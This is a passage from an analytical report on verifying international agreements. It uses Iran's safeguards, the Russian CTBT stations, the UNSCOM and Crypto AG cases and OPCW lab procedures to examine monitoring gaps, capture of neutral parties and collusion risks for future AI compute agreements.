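In June 2022 the IAEA's Board censured Iran, which retaliated by disconnecting 27 cameras, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran also had the agency remove a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency could still reconstruct the record if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted far longer. About 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

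| Date | What the IAEA lost in Iran | Can it recover the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Access to the recordings and to the workshops that make centrifuges | Possible at first, while the recordings were safe |
| June 2021 | Recordings from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, after an incident damaged the equipment | No |
| June 2022 | The 27 cameras and the two measuring devices | No, for the production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate |
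| June 2025 | Accounting reports, and access to the enrichment plants and the enriched uranium | Partly, by measuring what is left |

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains the finding on centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate. Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021, but the agency couldn't rule out production at the workshop during the previous six months.

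### The missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. That autumn, inspectors visited many undamaged sites under procedures agreed in Cairo, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in early June and mid-September.

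IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's measure. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has not checked it for almost 18 months.

If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample what they find, but the bombing has made the result harder to interpret. If they find 400 kg, the missing 41 kg, roughly one weapon's worth, might lie under rubble, or someone might have driven it away before they came. The agency has seen regular traffic in satellite images around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored the material. It also saw activity at two enrichment sites but, Newsday reported, couldn't confirm its purpose without access. It doesn't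 know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran announced on 12 June 2025, because the war began on the day inspectors were due to see it.

Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Iran can't give safe access to sites that are under attack or threat, and that the agency itself left for the same reason. He adds that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform. Iran also fears leaks of information about its programme. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for such information.

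These reasons carry some weight, particularly for the bombed sites. The agency replies that Iran agreed to the halt in 2025 and that the safeguards agreement can't be suspended. Danger to inspectors also doesn't explain why Iran has stopped sending written accounts, or why the agency can't visit most of the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 bombing left undamaged. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, and nine months later it still didn't know where the plant was.

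The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, over older questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Its statute required it to report this to the Security Council, but it put off the report at five meetings, a delay the UK government criticised in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Jerusalem Post, in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, expected little action from the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. On 19 November, four Western powers were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

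### Four quiet stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. Seismic and infrasound stations in the CTBT system detected the blast. Two days later the system's radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and the stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

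Russia gave two explanations that fit together badly. The station operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems, while Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the accident was none of the organisation's business and that sending data was voluntary. If the problems were technical, Russia had no need to claim a right to withhold data.

Ryabkov had a point legally. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) explains that the protocol isn't binding and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. An accident with a missile engine is also not a nuclear test explosion.

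Within about two weeks of the explosion, at least two of the stations were back and sending their stored readings, so little data was probably lost permanently. Russia faced no penalty for the missing data. Norway's radiation authority found traces of radioactive iodine in air sampled near the Russian border but couldn't link them to the accident. That October, the United States said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

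### How much silence reveals

Silence alerts other states, but how much it tells them depends on how often honest hosts go silent. Suppose that a host has a one-in-a-hundred chance of hiding a violation in any given week, and that a host with something to hide cuts the data half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a silent host is hiding something:

| Chance that an honest host loses the data in a given week | Chance that a silent host is hiding a violation |
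|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

A verifier can make a station's silence stronger evidence that the host switched it off by buying batteries and a second communication link, which make accidental outages rarer. Four stations would be extremely unlikely to go quiet within days of each other if their faults were independent, but stations in one country may share a network, in which case a single fault could silence all four.

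War makes a host's silence even weaker evidence of diversion, because a host that had diverted nothing might also keep inspectors away from a site that could be bombed again. Iran's silence about the bombed plants is therefore weak evidence. The verifier can learn more by offering a way around the stated obstacle, as the IAEA did with the office in Tehran. A host with a real communication fault should welcome a technician with a satellite link, and a host that refuses one can no longer blame the fault.

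Switching off monitoring makes sense for the host if what it hides is worth more than the penalty it expects. In the cases above, the formal penalty came late or not at all. The informal consequences can be more serious, since a state that nobody can check also can't show a nervous rival that it is complying.

### Storage, outside observers and deadlines

Local storage is the simplest remedy. If a device has its own battery and keeps signed, numbered records, cutting its cable only delays the evidence. But when the host has the only copy, it can withhold or lose it, as the Iranian recordings show. The network gateway proposed for AI data centres handles this better, because the verifier already holds the hashes when a dispute begins and knows exactly which records are missing.

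Monitoring from outside the territory doesn't depend on the host's cooperation. It works well for explosions, whose waves cross borders, and fairly well for new buildings. It works badly for the contents of a tunnel and worse for a data centre, where satellite images may show the cooling equipment but not whether a training run is permitted.

An agreement can also treat silence as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could count as a procedural violation and create a presumption of a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Similarly, under Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can find that the agency is "not able to verify" that nothing has gone missing, without proving that anything has. Najafi objects that the IAEA's statute requires credible evidence of a breach and that the agency has never reported a diversion. The agreements leave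 room for this dispute over who bears the burden of proof. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that there is no agreed definition of non-compliance with safeguards.

A stricter rule needs a deadline, but treating every missed deadline as a breach would mean accusing many innocent hosts. If each of the 294 certified CTBT stations had one two-week failure every five years, a two-week limit would produce about 59 accusations a year. A more workable rule would give the host a fixed time to accept a repair team and treat only a refusal as a breach.

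The penalty can also be the default, so that states have to vote to stop it. The 2015 deal let a participant bring back the old UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and six resolutions came back into force. Two permanent members of the Council refuse to recognise them, according to Najafi. The rule has not restored the monitoring, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

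### Chips that need a licence

AI chips allow a more forceful remedy, because the verifier could make their speed depend on continued monitoring. A renewable licence would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip stores a public key and accepts only licences signed with the matching private key. A licence names one chip and covers a limited time or amount of computing.
2. Before it runs out, the host asks the verifier for another.
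3. The verifier checks that its taps are working and that the host is admitting its inspectors, then signs.
4. A chip without a valid licence slows to a small fraction of its normal speed.

This gives the verifier the leverage that the host has at a uranium plant. A host that cuts off the verifier there keeps its centrifuges, but here it would soon lose the use of its chips.

If a host breaks off contact, its chips keep working until their licences expire. A host with 200,000 chips on 30-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly, would get an average of 15 more days from each chip, or 3 million chip-days in total. Seven-day licences would cut this to 700,000 chip-days, which is still more than 5,000 chips could do in four months. Even shorter licences would reduce the total further but leave less time to repair an accidental fault.

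The arrangement would let a rival slow the host's data centres, which may by then run its hospitals or its army. The verifier could refuse licences in a trade dispute or on the eve of a war, and a thief with the signing key could hold the whole fleet to ransom. The host is also penalised for an interruption that the verifier caused. The IAEA's inspectors left Iran because other states were bombing it, and under a licence scheme their departure could have started the countdown. China's regulator summoned Nvidia over a suspected hidden control in the H20, so it would be hard to persuade the regulator to accept an openly declared one.

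Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. They describe requiring shared approval for any enforcement, and a milder variant in which the verifier sees every licence but can't refuse one. Under that variant, the host could keep its chips running in a crisis, but the verifier would know which chips were licensed and for how long. The verifier could compare the total licensed chip time with the declared work, and a sudden jump in licences would itself be a warning.

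It is hard to prove to the chip that the verifier has seen the licence without giving the verifier a way to block it. One possible solution is to have three independent record-keepers and let the chip accept a receipt from any one of them. This protects the host fairly well from being cut off, but one record-keeper secretly helping the host could issue a receipt and hide the record. Requiring receipts from two of the three is the obvious compromise, as with shared keys for the chip's software.

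Placing the monitor in the path of the traffic is a gentler way to tie monitoring to the host's own interests, and it doesn't require the verifier to have a remote switch. In the gateway design, every packet passes through the warden, so a host that cuts the warden's power also cuts off its own customers, unless it can get an unrecorded cable past the guards.

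## When the neutral party is captured or coerced

Designers of verification systems like to give certain jobs to a neutral party, meaning a state, agency or laboratory that both sides expect to be impartial. It can keep records of chip licences, supply equipment (such as the third cluster in Cankaya's auditing environment), hold one of the keys needed to change a chip's software, or test samples that inspectors have collected. It can also decide which reading to accept when the host's device and the verifier's device disagree, since each side will believe its own.

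This assumes that the neutral party stays neutral. A determined state can plant its own people on the staff, secretly buy the company that makes the equipment, threaten to withhold funding, force out an official or hack the office. A captured neutral party can do more harm than an open opponent, because nobody watches it as closely and its vote gives one rival the majority under a two-out-of-three rule.

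### Antennas in the inspectors' equipment

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for many of its experts and much of its equipment, and the United States used this dependence to collect intelligence in two separate operations.

UNSCOM knew about one of these eavesdropping operations. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that for nearly three years the United States had listened, on and off, to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors used commercial devices, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM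 had some reason to want the recordings, because it suspected those forces of hiding banned weapons.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post report of March 1999. In 1996 American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. According to US officials, they also hid antennas in the system to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The UN secretary-general and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about the eavesdropping.

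The White House and the State Department wouldn't comment directly. A Clinton administration spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone towards overthrowing the Iraqi government. That denial didn't cover the hidden antennas, which weren't gathering intelligence to support UNSCOM.

One government had supplied the relay system, and its technicians installed and ran it. No one else examined it. If specialists from two or three other countries had taken the equipment apart before it went to Baghdad, they might well have found the antennas. Iraq had the strongest motive to look, but little say over what UNSCOM brought in. These reports suggest that Saddam Hussein's fear of espionage was justified.

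The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished. A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to UNSCOM. Employing inspectors directly removes one source of divided loyalty, although a UN employee can still work secretly for a government.

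At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, and gave itself a much larger role in managing it. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising the new body's chairman. Closer supervision makes it harder for one state to secretly capture an inspectorate, but it also gives several states a chance to obstruct its work openly.

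### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG, based in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to governments. Its customers came from some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that both agencies could easily read customers' messages.

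Crypto AG had no role in verifying a treaty, but its position was like that of a neutral supplier of monitoring devices. Swissinfo describes it as doing business "under the guise of Swiss neutrality". The customers knew that the company was Swiss but not who owned it. They needed someone they trusted to examine the ciphers, which would have made ownership much less important. Random selection wouldn't have protected them from a weakness built into every copy.

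Vumetric's *Swiss spies knew about Crypto AG compromise* (2020) says the operation ended in about 2018, so it lasted nearly half a century. Rumours circulated for much of that time, but they evidently didn't drive away enough customers to close the business. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) points out that specialists already knew about the backdoors, and that the new material was the detail in the CIA's own classified history, which journalists had obtained.

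Switzerland's parliamentary oversight committee found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG, according to a translated summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages and failed to tell the responsible minister. A rival that chooses a neutral state to hold a layer should therefore ask who supervises that state's intelligence services, because its ministers may make honest promises that their own officials are undermining.

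### How to remove a director general

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first director general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term that was due to run until May 2005.

According to *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which later heard Bustani's case, the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked him to resign on 28 February 2002. It accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani claimed that it had also threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has long maintained that the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which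 would have complicated the American case for war.

On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The motion failed, with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference of member states. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

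The two bodies count votes differently. The Conference ignores abstentions and needs two-thirds of the states that vote for or against. The motion passed with 48 of 55 votes, and a statement published by the Acronym Institute confirms that it had more than the required two-thirds. Under the Council's rule, 48 votes out of 98 would have been far too few. States that disliked the dismissal but didn't want to offend Washington could abstain, and their abstentions helped it pass.

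The OPCW argued that the decision was political and outside the tribunal's powers, and that some members already doubted Bustani's management when they renewed his term. The tribunal rejected the first argument and didn't decide whether he had managed the organisation well. It ruled that a dismissal like this could be justified only by grave misconduct, and only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence. The convention had a procedure for appointing a director general but lacked the safeguard of a procedure for dismissing one.

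The judgment came nearly 15 months after the vote. Bustani, who hadn't asked for his job back, won the salary he would have earned until 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The captured organisation, the OPCW, had to pay, and the United States bore only its share as a member.

A state can also apply financial pressure without a vote or secret agents, by paying late or by ending its funding for a programme, and it can always cite its own budget problems. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A month earlier, Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, called for more support for the OPCW. An agreement could reduce this risk by collecting several years' contributions in advance and capping any one state's share, though a large state may not want to join on those terms.

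### Four officers in a hotel car park

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and the OPCW ran its own tests.

On 10 April four officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. Three days later they were in a car outside the Marriott Hotel, next to the OPCW's headquarters, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). An archived report on News Sniffer says they had hidden an antenna under a coat and pointed it at the building to capture staff logins from the wifi network. They also had train tickets to Basel and had searched online for the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute that tests samples for the OPCW. An earlier attempt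 on the OPCW had failed.

Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the operation, and the Netherlands expelled the men at once. The OPCW's security owed much to the host country's counter-intelligence. The organisation could have protected itself better by keeping sensitive work off any network that could be reached from the street, or by requiring a second check at login so that a stolen password alone would be useless. Britain was also a party to the dispute that the OPCW was examining. Its help doesn't cast doubt on the tests, but a neutral body that relies on one side's intelligence services for protection is easier to accuse of bias.

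| Case | How long it lasted | How it came out | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM's relay system | From 1996 until the inspections ended in 1998, at most | US officials spoke to a newspaper in 1999 | Examination of equipment by someone other than the supplier |
| Crypto AG | About 48 years | Journalists obtained the CIA's own history | Independent examination of the ciphers |
| Bustani's removal | 53 days from the request to resign to the dismissal | It happened in public | A fair procedure for dismissal |
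| The OPCW's wifi network | Three days, without success | The Dutch government announced it nearly six months later | A network that outsiders couldn't reach |

The two secret captures became known because people in the capturing state talked or kept written records. Captures that nobody leaked wouldn't be in the table, so it can't show how often capture happens.

### Splitting the sample

The OPCW's main protection against a captured laboratory is never to depend on one. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The procedure works roughly like this:

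1. Inspectors collect the sample with the host's representatives present. The host may keep a portion, so it can test the material itself if it disputes the result.
2. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the rest. It adds blanks, which contain the same soil or water without the suspect chemical, and controls, which contain a chemical that it has put there on purpose.
3. The director general sends a set to each chosen laboratory, normally in different states.
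4. The laboratories work separately and send back their reports.

The blanks and controls test the laboratories. A laboratory that finds poison in a blank has contaminated its equipment or is lying, and one that finds none in a control is incompetent or lying.

Suppose a dishonest laboratory wants to report that a contaminated sample is clean. It receives the sample, a blank and a control, with labels that don't show which is which. It finds the chemical in two of the three vials and has to guess which to deny, so it has a 50 per cent chance of denying the control and exposing itself. A presentation by Atas shows that laboratories receive two such sets in the OPCW's qualifying tests, so a dishonest one would have a 25 per cent chance of guessing right both times. This works only if the control contains the same chemical as the sample, or a very similar one. Otherwise, the laboratory can often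 tell which vial is the sample.

The control samples caused a dispute over Salisbury. On 14 April 2018, the day after the Dutch stopped the GRU officers, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Spiez Laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ, and that the OPCW had left this out of its report. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample prepared by its own laboratory. This is an ordinary reason for a laboratory to find such a chemical, but most of the public had never heard of control samples, and the Spiez Laboratory left the explanation to the OPCW.

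The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states. To stay on the list, a laboratory must normally take a test every year, and its last three grades must be at least two As and a B. Four are currently suspended and can't receive real samples. Only laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania have a C or a D in the published grades. A separate list covers biomedical samples, such as blood.

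Few of these laboratories are neutral. Judging by their names, about two-thirds belong to armed forces or defence research bodies. The list includes two laboratories each in the United States, Russia and China, and one in Iran. The network is neutral because it combines laboratories whose governments would be unlikely to agree on a lie.

Suppose one government could dictate the results of three of the 25 active laboratories, each in a different state. If the director general drew two laboratories at random, the government would control both in 3 of the 300 possible pairs, or 1 per cent, and at least one in 69, or 23 per cent. It could rarely get both laboratories to report the same false result, but in almost a quarter of draws it could produce a disagreement that casts doubt on a true one.

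In practice the director general chooses the laboratories, so a state that can remove the director general has some influence over the choice. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't say publicly which laboratories worked on a case. This secrecy makes it harder to bribe or hack the laboratories in time, but it also stops outsiders from checking that the two came from different camps. Despite the secrecy, the officers who had looked up Spiez evidently had a good idea of which laboratory to target.

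The IAEA has a similar network. Its own laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and others in member states analyse many of its samples. The agency codes the samples so that a laboratory doesn't know which country they came from, and sends parts of the same sample to more than one laboratory when the result is important.

### Whether to have a neutral party at all

Two rivals could check each other directly without a neutral party, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but other countries would then have to take their word for the results. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Building Global Capacity* (2014) argues that taking some part in verification is the most effective reassurance for states without nuclear weapons. Many countries already have useful skills from nuclear medicine or satellite mapping, although organising them would take years. Not every state has to join, because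 many would accept the agreed judgement of other countries they trust.

The other argument for a neutral party is that someone has to decide whether a breach has occurred. Caughley's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* divides verification into monitoring, analysing the evidence and making that decision. The host and the verifier can share the monitoring by using hashes and duplicate devices, and they can run the same analysis twice. But if they disagree about whether there was a breach, there is no majority to settle it. Under the CTBT, each state judges for itself, which protects the treaty organisation from some of the pressure that Bustani faced but leaves disputes unresolved.

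The more a neutral party decides, the more a rival gains by capturing it. A rival that corrupts the only judge doesn't need to fool any sensors. Small states trade with large ones and buy weapons from them, so a small state may be neutral about the agreement but not free to say what it finds. A powerful state can also ignore a verdict it dislikes, in which case the neutral party has taken on the risk for little benefit.

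The four cases suggest that a neutral party's job matters more than its country. Neutral parties do best where someone else can check their work, as with split samples or one key out of three. Crypto AG came from a neutral country, but its customers couldn't check its work. Judging falls somewhere between. Nobody can repeat a judgement like a measurement, but a judge can publish the reasons, and the rules can protect the judge from dismissal.

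### Neutral parties for AI agreements

Several proposals for AI verification include a role for a neutral party: Harack and colleagues' shared data centre, one of Cankaya's three clusters, and Ilhan and colleagues' checks on chipmaking. Negotiators would have to choose a state or laboratory for each role, and chemical weapons verification offers only a partial model.

Sending samples to a second chemical laboratory poses little risk to secrecy because contaminated soil is seldom a state secret, but a model's weights are, and every extra laboratory that receives them is another place where they could leak. This favours Cankaya's plan of keeping all the machines in the host's building.

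The neutral party would also have trouble finding neutral hardware. A cluster supplied by, say, Switzerland or Singapore would probably run on chips designed by Nvidia or another company from one of the rival states. The supplier's neutrality would then be as poor a guide to the chips as Crypto AG's Swiss address was to its machines. Cankaya's split between a fast, untrusted machine and a small device that sends it commands would help, because the neutral state would have to build only the small device.

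The OPCW's qualifying tests would be easier to copy. The agreement could require a facility to examine a batch containing some records that both sides know are false before it checks real ones. The two sides could then keep mixing false records into its ordinary work, and suspend a facility that missed them. The false records would have to look like real ones, as with the chemical controls.

The neutral party's technicians would still spend long periods in the host's country, where the host could court or threaten them. The state that sends them could reduce this risk by rotating them often and sending them in pairs, preferably with a colleague from another neutral state.

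## How far separation protects against collusion

A host that corrupts the neutral party's technician disables one layer. Whether that matters depends on how many other layers could reveal the same violation and who holds them. Anyone drafting an agreement can estimate this in four steps:

1. Pick one violation, such as a forbidden training run in a declared data centre.
2. List the layers that could reveal it and estimate how often each would miss it.
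3. Write down who holds each layer, including whoever builds the equipment.
4. List the groups that might work together. For each group, strike out the layers it could disable and multiply the miss rates of the rest.

Suppose four layers (network taps, power meters, chip logs and staff interviews) each miss the training run 20 per cent of the time. One supplier builds the taps and the meters for the verifier. A neutral agency runs the interviews, and a chip company outside the host's country makes the chips. If the host moves the work to a hidden data centre, only the interviews can reveal it.

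| Who works together | Chance of a miss, declared data centre | Chance of a miss, hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% | 20% |
| Host and neutral agency | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 100% |
| Host and the verifier's supplier | 0.2² = 4% | 20% |
| Host, neutral agency and supplier | 20% | 100% |

In the declared data centre, the host could do the most damage by colluding with the verifier's own supplier, which the verifier may watch less closely than it would a foreign agency. Buying the meters from a second company would cut the 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent without adding any equipment, whereas buying a fifth layer from the same supplier would leave it unchanged.

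If the chip company were under the host's laws, the host would effectively hold the chip logs too, and every figure in the declared column would be five times higher. Nobody has measured real miss rates for these layers, so the numbers are useful for comparing arrangements but not for predicting how often a host would succeed. The numbers also depend on the remaining layers failing independently.

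### Groups that could learn the host's secrets

The same list of groups matters for secrecy. The host and the verifier may want to compute a verdict together, such as whether a secret log passes a secret test, without showing the log or the test to anybody. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. Each party holds random-looking pieces of the data, and the parties exchange messages that reveal only the agreed answer. If the secrecy is "unconditional", even a colluding group with unlimited computing power learns nothing beyond that answer.

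If colluders pool what they know but otherwise follow the rules, the parties can compute any function if and only if no two of the possible colluding groups together include everyone. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer worked out this condition in 1997, and *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates it.

One method of computing shows where the condition comes from:

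1. Cut each secret number into random pieces that add up to it, one piece for each possible colluding group.
2. Give each piece to everyone *outside* its group. Every group then lacks one piece, and the others tell it nothing.
3. To add two secrets, each party adds the matching pieces it holds.
4. To multiply two secrets, the parties need the product of every piece of one with every piece of the other. For any two groups, somebody must therefore hold both groups' pieces, which means belonging to neither group.
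5. The parties cut these products into fresh pieces and continue. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any calculation.

If two groups together include every party, nobody can do the multiplication in step 4. This can't happen with a host, a verifier and a neutral party if only one of them can be corrupted at a time, because any two of them leave out the third.

The protection requires that no two possible colluding groups together include every party. This condition fails if the neutral party might side with either the host or the verifier, because the possible groups are then host plus neutral and verifier plus neutral, which together include all three. It also fails if the neutral party would only ever side with the host, because that pair and the verifier alone still include everyone. Adding a fourth party that joins neither side would satisfy the condition. But if each new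 party belongs to one of two camps, the condition fails however many parties there are.

Colluders who break the rules are harder to guard against, and the condition becomes that no three possible groups may together include everyone. Three parties fail this condition if any one of them could be corrupt. Suppose the host tells the neutral party that a number is 5, and the verifier reports that the host told it 7. The neutral party can't tell which of them is lying. Adding a fourth party solves the problem if no two of the four collude. A broadcast channel also solves it, because everyone can confirm that they all heard the same message. With a broadcast channel, the two-group condition is enough again if a tiny chance of error is acceptable.

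Fitzi and colleagues also found a middle case that fits a respected agency rather well. Three parties are enough, again with a tiny chance of error, if one, here the agency, might eavesdrop but never break the rules, while either of the others might do anything. For example, a spy might read the agency's files while its staff still follow the procedure. The agency learns nothing about the inputs unless one of the other two helps it.

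Where the condition fails, the parties need further assumptions. They can make the cryptographic assumption that nobody can break certain codes in a reasonable time. Two parties can then compute a verdict without a neutral party, although either may still quit before the other has the answer. Alternatively, they can rely partly on walls and guards, as the system in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* does.

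In Cankaya's auditing environment, nothing leaves the room unless all three clusters approve it. If the neutral party sided with the host, the verifier's cluster would block a false record. If it sided with the verifier, the host's cluster would block the release of the weights. This protects better against a neutral party that takes sides than unconditional mathematical guarantees can, but only while the room stays physically secure.

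### When cheating doesn't pay

An agreement may not need to make cheating impossible if the parties fear being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties who will break the rules if they expect to get away with it. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that parties follow the rules and only snoop, which is too optimistic, or that they will do anything, which is hard to guard against efficiently. Aumann and Lindell think covert cheating is common in business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is embarrassing.

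Their guarantee depends on a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε × *p*. If ε is 1, they always catch a cheat.

Their protocol for two parties resembles the dismantling of spare warhead detectors. One party prepares *n* encrypted copies of a calculation. The other party opens all but one to check that they are honest, then runs the last. Someone who rigs one copy escapes only if the other party happens to leave that copy unopened, which has a chance of 1/*n*. A further safeguard splits each digit of the input into *m* random parts, and together they give

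ε = (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ).

With *n* = *m* = 3, ε is one half, and it rises to about 0.9 with *n* = *m* = 10. The three-copy version takes only a few times as much work as a protocol with no protection against rule-breakers.

How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on the stakes. Call the chance *q*, the host's gain from cheating *G* and the cost of exposure *C*. If the host keeps its gain even after exposure, cheating doesn't pay when

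*q* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure also takes away the gain, a smaller *C* is enough, and the condition is *q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. Aumann and Lindell compare this to bank robbery, where a robber is harder to deter if he may keep the money after his arrest. AI mostly resembles that harder case, because if inspectors prove in June that the host trained a forbidden model in March, the host still has the model and probably several copies.

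| Who works together | Chance of detection, declared data centre | Cost of exposure needed if the host keeps its gain | Cost needed if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 99.84% | 1.002 × *G* | 0.002 × *G* |
| Host and neutral agency | 99.2% | 1.01 × *G* | 0.008 × *G* |
| Host and the verifier's supplier | 96% | 1.04 × *G* | 0.04 × *G* |
| Host, neutral agency and supplier | 80% | 1.25 × *G* | 0.25 × *G* |

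A penalty worth one and a quarter times the gain is enough even against the largest group in the table. If the penalty is worth only half the gain, even certain detection doesn't deter a host that keeps what it made. Once several parties hold the layers, negotiators may therefore get more from a credible penalty than from a fifth layer. But the cases of North Korea and Iran suggest that the penalty may be harder to get.

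### The price of a bribe

The host's partners also have something to lose, so the host has to offer each of them enough to outweigh the risk. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) study a similar problem, assuming that regulators aren't benevolent and may make corrupt deals with the firm they oversee. They find that splitting the tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator has less room to misbehave and they compete with one another.

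The same should apply to layers. Suppose the host needs three layers to stay silent, and any holder it approaches has a 30 per cent chance of reporting the approach. If one party holds all three layers, the host has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a report. With three separate holders, the chance falls to 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the firm being willing to accept the corrupt offers whatever its private circumstances, and on competition between the regulators. If the layer-holders all want the violation to happen, they have no reason to compete, and the host doesn't have to pay them.

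### Euratom and the complaint about self-inspection

The Soviet Union had this worry about Euratom, the nuclear agency that Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in 1957. Euratom's own inspectors checked the members' nuclear plants without outsiders, partly because of fear of industrial espionage. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, relates that a senior French official objected to the IAEA in 1964 because its inspectors could come from "any country, like Russia".

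The first American draft of the NPT, in 1965, would have accepted either IAEA inspection or an "equivalent", which in practice meant Euratom's. The Soviet side, whose negotiators included Timerbaev, called this "self-monitoring". Its main concern was a West German bomb, and Goldschmidt writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the Soviets thought Euratom would to some extent let the Germans inspect themselves.

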